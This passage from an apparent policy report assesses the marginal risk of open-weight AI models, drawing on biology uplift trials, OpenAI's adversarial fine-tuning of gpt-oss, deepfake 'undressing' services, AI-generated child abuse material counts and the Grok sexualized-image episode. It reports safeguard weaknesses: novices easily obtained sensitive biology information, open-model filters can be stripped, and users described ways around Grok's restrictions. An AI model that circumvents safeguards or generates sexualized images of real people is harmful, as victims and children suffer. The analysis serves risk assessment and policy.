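Uplift is already much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone, so the novices were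 not making full use of them.

The models that Zhang and colleagues name are closed, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. With safeguards that weak, an equally capable open model would probably have added little risk in 2025. It would add more today if closed services have since tightened their safeguards.

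In its own trials, Anthropic also found notable uplift when novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, and Zhang and colleagues note that this contributed to its stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4. In a 2026 trial of 33 biologists with doctorates, Anthropic reported average scores of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though nobody produced a fully viable plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

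Uplift in a trial does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasts are opinions, but they suggest that risk may rise much less than uplift.

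### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, is a direct attempt at step 4 of the framework, evidence of marginal risk. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, as it feared an attacker would. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system. It then compared the fine-tuned model's results with those of other open and closed models.

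In both fields, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. Gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI compared the model with closed models and made a serious effort to find out what fine-tuning can do, both of which were missing in 2023. Gopal and colleagues had spent about $20 on extra virology training for Llama 2, which made no appreciable difference. But OpenAI measured the model's scores, not what people could do with it, and laboratory evidence shows that the two can differ widely. METR (2026) notes that o3, which OpenAI used as a reassuring comparison, outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their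 own specialties. Yet in the Active Site trial, where o3 was one of the models used, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it.

METR, whose author helped to run the Active Site trial, proposes holding large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial has worrying results. METR acknowledges that the plan doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back. An open release is one of these, so the developer would need the evidence beforehand, but the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year.

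The objection to baselines that move with each release applies to both of OpenAI's comparisons. The next developer can count gpt-oss among the existing open models. A later open model can also be far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still trail the best closed models, as gpt-oss did.

OpenAI's case also relied on a threshold that does not move when a competitor releases a new model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, and o3 was below the "High" level. This is a stronger argument for release than being no worse than what is already available, provided that OpenAI set the level in the right place and does not raise it later.

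## Intimate imagery and child abuse material: observed misuse

Researchers could observe actual misuse involving intimate imagery and child abuse material, rather than imagining it or staging it in a trial. They could count the images in circulation, the websites selling them and the customized models used to make them. These counts show that people are being harmed, and sometimes which tools the abusers used.

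Observed cases give an incomplete picture because abusers share much of this material in private and companies can keep researchers out. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch reports that the social network X blocked its work on non-consensual AI images on its platform. Reports can rise because there is more abuse, or only because more people know where to report it. An image also rarely comes with proof of which model made it.

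### The Graphika study of "undressing" services

In *A Revealing Picture*, Lakatos (2023) of Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, identified 34 providers whose websites turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. The traffic-analysis firm Similarweb estimated that these sites had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Spam linking to these services on platforms including Reddit and X had grown by more than 2,000 percent since the start of that year, and 52 related Telegram groups had at least a million users.

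Lakatos identified open image models as the main driver of this growth. More providers could use them to make realistic images cheaply, and customers did not have to run a model themselves. So most people who used an open model in this way did so through a website that someone else had built on it.

The figures measure interest and advertising. Some visitors will have looked and left, and it is hard to judge scale from a 2,000 percent rise without the starting number. Kapoor and colleagues gave the study a partial mark for evidence of marginal risk because it linked the growth to open models but did not compare them with closed models or with older tools such as Photoshop. It also did not examine existing defenses or describe the harm that face-swapping software was already doing.

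The missing comparison matters because a provider could have built the same website on a closed model if that model's developer had allowed it. In 2023 the filters on closed image services made this harder, so Lakatos's explanation is probably right, but the traffic figures alone can't establish it.

### The six steps applied to altered images

Kapoor and colleagues also ran their own assessment of digitally altered NCII. They reached a very different conclusion from the one on automated vulnerability detection, where they judged the marginal risk to be low.

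The framework's first step is to identify the threat. The perpetrators are usually individuals, or groups that gather on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram. They target both people they know and public figures.

The existing risk was serious. People had long used Photoshop to fake sexual images, and face-swapping tools became popular in the decade before the paper. One Telegram bot using older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Some abusers used fakes for extortion, but victims suffered psychological harm even without it.

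Existing defenses against creating such images were weak, because the software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely. Some open-source communities tried to discourage abusive uses, but people could get the tools elsewhere. Defenses against distributing the images worked better. Social media companies can remove images, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

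At step 4, the authors found that open models had added to the risk. Users could fine-tune them to produce sexual images of one specific person. Once somebody had shared such a model, others could use it without the editing skill that Photoshop had always required. The developer of a closed model can enforce filters, but users of an open model can easily get around them. The authors also cited several incidents in which people had used open models to make these images.

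In step 5, the authors considered it generally infeasible to stop image models from spreading, because many can run on a phone or laptop. They thought a crackdown could still work against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to making NCII. Legislators had proposed penalties, but the authors doubted how well these would work on anonymous or encrypted channels.

Finally, they assumed that people will go on misusing models already released, even if future ones have robust safeguards, and that strict moderation on large platforms may push abusers to small ones or to the dark web. They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk at present" and that plausible defenses seemed hard.

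The assessment is persuasive about Photoshop but less complete about closed models, because it relies on what their developers *can* do to prevent abuse without measuring what they actually do.

### Tailored models after 2024

Later research gives a better idea of how many tailored models exist. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share customized image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some models depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer analysis of about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women.

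Download counts don't measure how many images people made, and not all of these models are for sexual use. Creators had tagged 14.5 percent of the Celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude". The tags probably understate how many were meant for sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and creators had a reason to hide that purpose. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and Hawkins and colleagues suggested that banning the most active uploaders could slow the supply.

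Civitai went further in May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, and banned models made to recreate real people's likenesses. Kapoor and colleagues had called such a crackdown feasible. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then organized to archive more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that the sharing of such tools on the message board 4chan spiked briefly two months after the ban, possibly because users had moved there.

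In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed account of what people make with these models. They collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual images of real people, and identified 24,105 such images and videos. Of the models that users shared there for making sexual content, 63 percent had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available elsewhere.

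Despite these findings, the ban may still lead casual users to give up when they find nothing on Civitai, though nobody has measured how many did. Removal works much less well once copies exist, so Cui and colleagues want platforms to stop harmful models before publication.

The crackdown also has uneven benefits. Removing the models shared for imitating a specific person would protect celebrities more than classmates or former partners, because those models overwhelmingly depicted famous women. About 56 percent of the material that Cui and colleagues found depicted people who were not celebrities, and newer tools can work from a single photograph, with no model tailored to the victim.

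In the study, an automated detector attributed about 42 percent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15 percent to Flux, another family with downloadable versions. It attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, also an open model. These figures are estimates, and they exclude photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector often misclassified those as real. Flux also has versions that its developer offers only as a service, so the label doesn't prove that a user had downloaded the weights. Still, the open families' lead is too large for small errors to explain.

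In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not regulate the AI models that make them. It gives victims a remedy when a fake appears on a large platform, but it does little about a fake that a stranger makes and keeps private.

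### Child sexual abuse material

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) is the only study that Kapoor and colleagues marked complete on all six steps. It was a joint project of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against the sexual exploitation of children. Thiel and colleagues estimated that less than 1 percent of the material on forums dedicated to sharing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was photorealistic and computer-generated. Most of that share came from Stable Diffusion models.

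A study's mark for marginal risk reflects how completely it analyzes the risk, not how large the risk is, so a full mark is compatible with a figure below 1 percent. Thiel and colleagues also identified harms that a percentage does not capture. Offenders can train a model on images of a real victim and so abuse that child again. People caught with real material can claim that it is artificial. Moderators and police have to search through growing numbers of realistic fakes to find children who need rescuing, so even a modest number of fakes can delay help.

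The grade may still be a little generous. In explaining it, Kapoor and colleagues mention that open weights make monitoring and watermarking difficult, but they mention no measured comparison with closed models. Lakatos lost marks for omitting such a comparison.

Thiel and colleagues weighed several defenses. Platforms already compare uploads with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but a newly generated image is not on any list. Watermarks could mark an image as artificial, but users had disabled the one in Stable Diffusion. Developers could remove abuse images from their training data. In a follow-up described in Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, investigators found hundreds of known abuse images in an open dataset used to train popular models. Cleaning the data helps only with future models, though.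 In November 2024, a Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) still named variants of an early Stable Diffusion model as the most popular means of making such material in dark-web communities.

The best later counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds this material and has it removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined total grew by only 14 percent. These figures imply that still images fell by about a third.

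The fall did not last. Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Such swings are a reason to be cautious about any single year's count. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators generate large sets depicting the same child, so finding a few collections can shift the total.

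AI material is still a small part of the whole, but how small depends on the unit:

| IWF count for 2025 | AI-generated | All confirmed material | AI count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 491 | 311,610 | 0.16% |
| Videos | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5.4% |

The totals come from the IWF's *Annual Report 2025* and *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, and the number of AI reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover a single image or a whole website, which may be why the two shares differ so much. Neither share is directly comparable with Thiel and colleagues' estimate of under 1 percent, which was for specialized forums.

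These IWF counts show that AI-made abuse material is a growing problem, but none of them separates open models from closed ones. Evidence on the contribution of openness has to come from studies like Thiel's. Two other series need even more care. The US clearinghouse NCMEC's counts of AI-related reports include cases in which a company found existing abuse images in data it had gathered to train a model. In Britain, children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these include images edited without AI.

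British law now bans AI image generators designed for child abuse material, as well as the material itself. In February 2025 the government introduced an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a generator. By October 2026 the ban was in force, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The ban adds criminal penalties to the defense that Kapoor and colleagues favored for NCII, a crackdown on tailored models. It can't remove copies of the generators that offenders already have, but it lets police act against someone who has one before finding any images.

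### Grok and the closed-model baseline

Open models have the worse record in all this research, but the largest known burst of sexualized images came from a closed model. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Using AI classifiers and manual checks, they conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

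The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 65 percent as sexualized and estimated that there were just over three million such images in total. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Both estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X and exclude what people made in private.

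The group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so its total of three million Grok images is not a count of nude images. The 24,105 items from 4chan were sexually explicit, so it would be misleading to compare the two totals and conclude that closed models do over a hundred times as much damage.

Even so, the episode weakens the assumption, behind the verdict on NCII, that closed models have working filters. Measured against Grok in the first week of January, the marginal risk of open models was smaller than it had been a month earlier, even though victims were no safer.

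X's response shows an advantage of closed models. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 or 9, and the number of images fell significantly. It added further restrictions on January 14, after which Grok's account mostly stopped responding to requests to put women in bikinis. No developer of an open model could have done this. But xAI acted only after a global outcry, and at first the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The advantage of a closed model therefore depends on whether its developer acts to stop abuse.

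Cui and colleagues collected their 4chan posts just after X had tightened its rules. Users shared links to Grok and other closed services, and a few described ways around the restrictions, but open models still accounted for most of the explicit material whose origin the detector could identify. This supports the original verdict for this kind of image. However, the posts are not a fair sample of all NCII, because people who could get what they wanted from Grok had no need to ask on 4chan.

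Governments also have different options for the two kinds of model. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations into the Grok images by late January, and Ofcom, the British regulator, was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). A regulator can investigate the one company behind a closed service, but with an open model it has to pursue the sites that share tailored versions, the platforms that carry the images and the individuals who make them.
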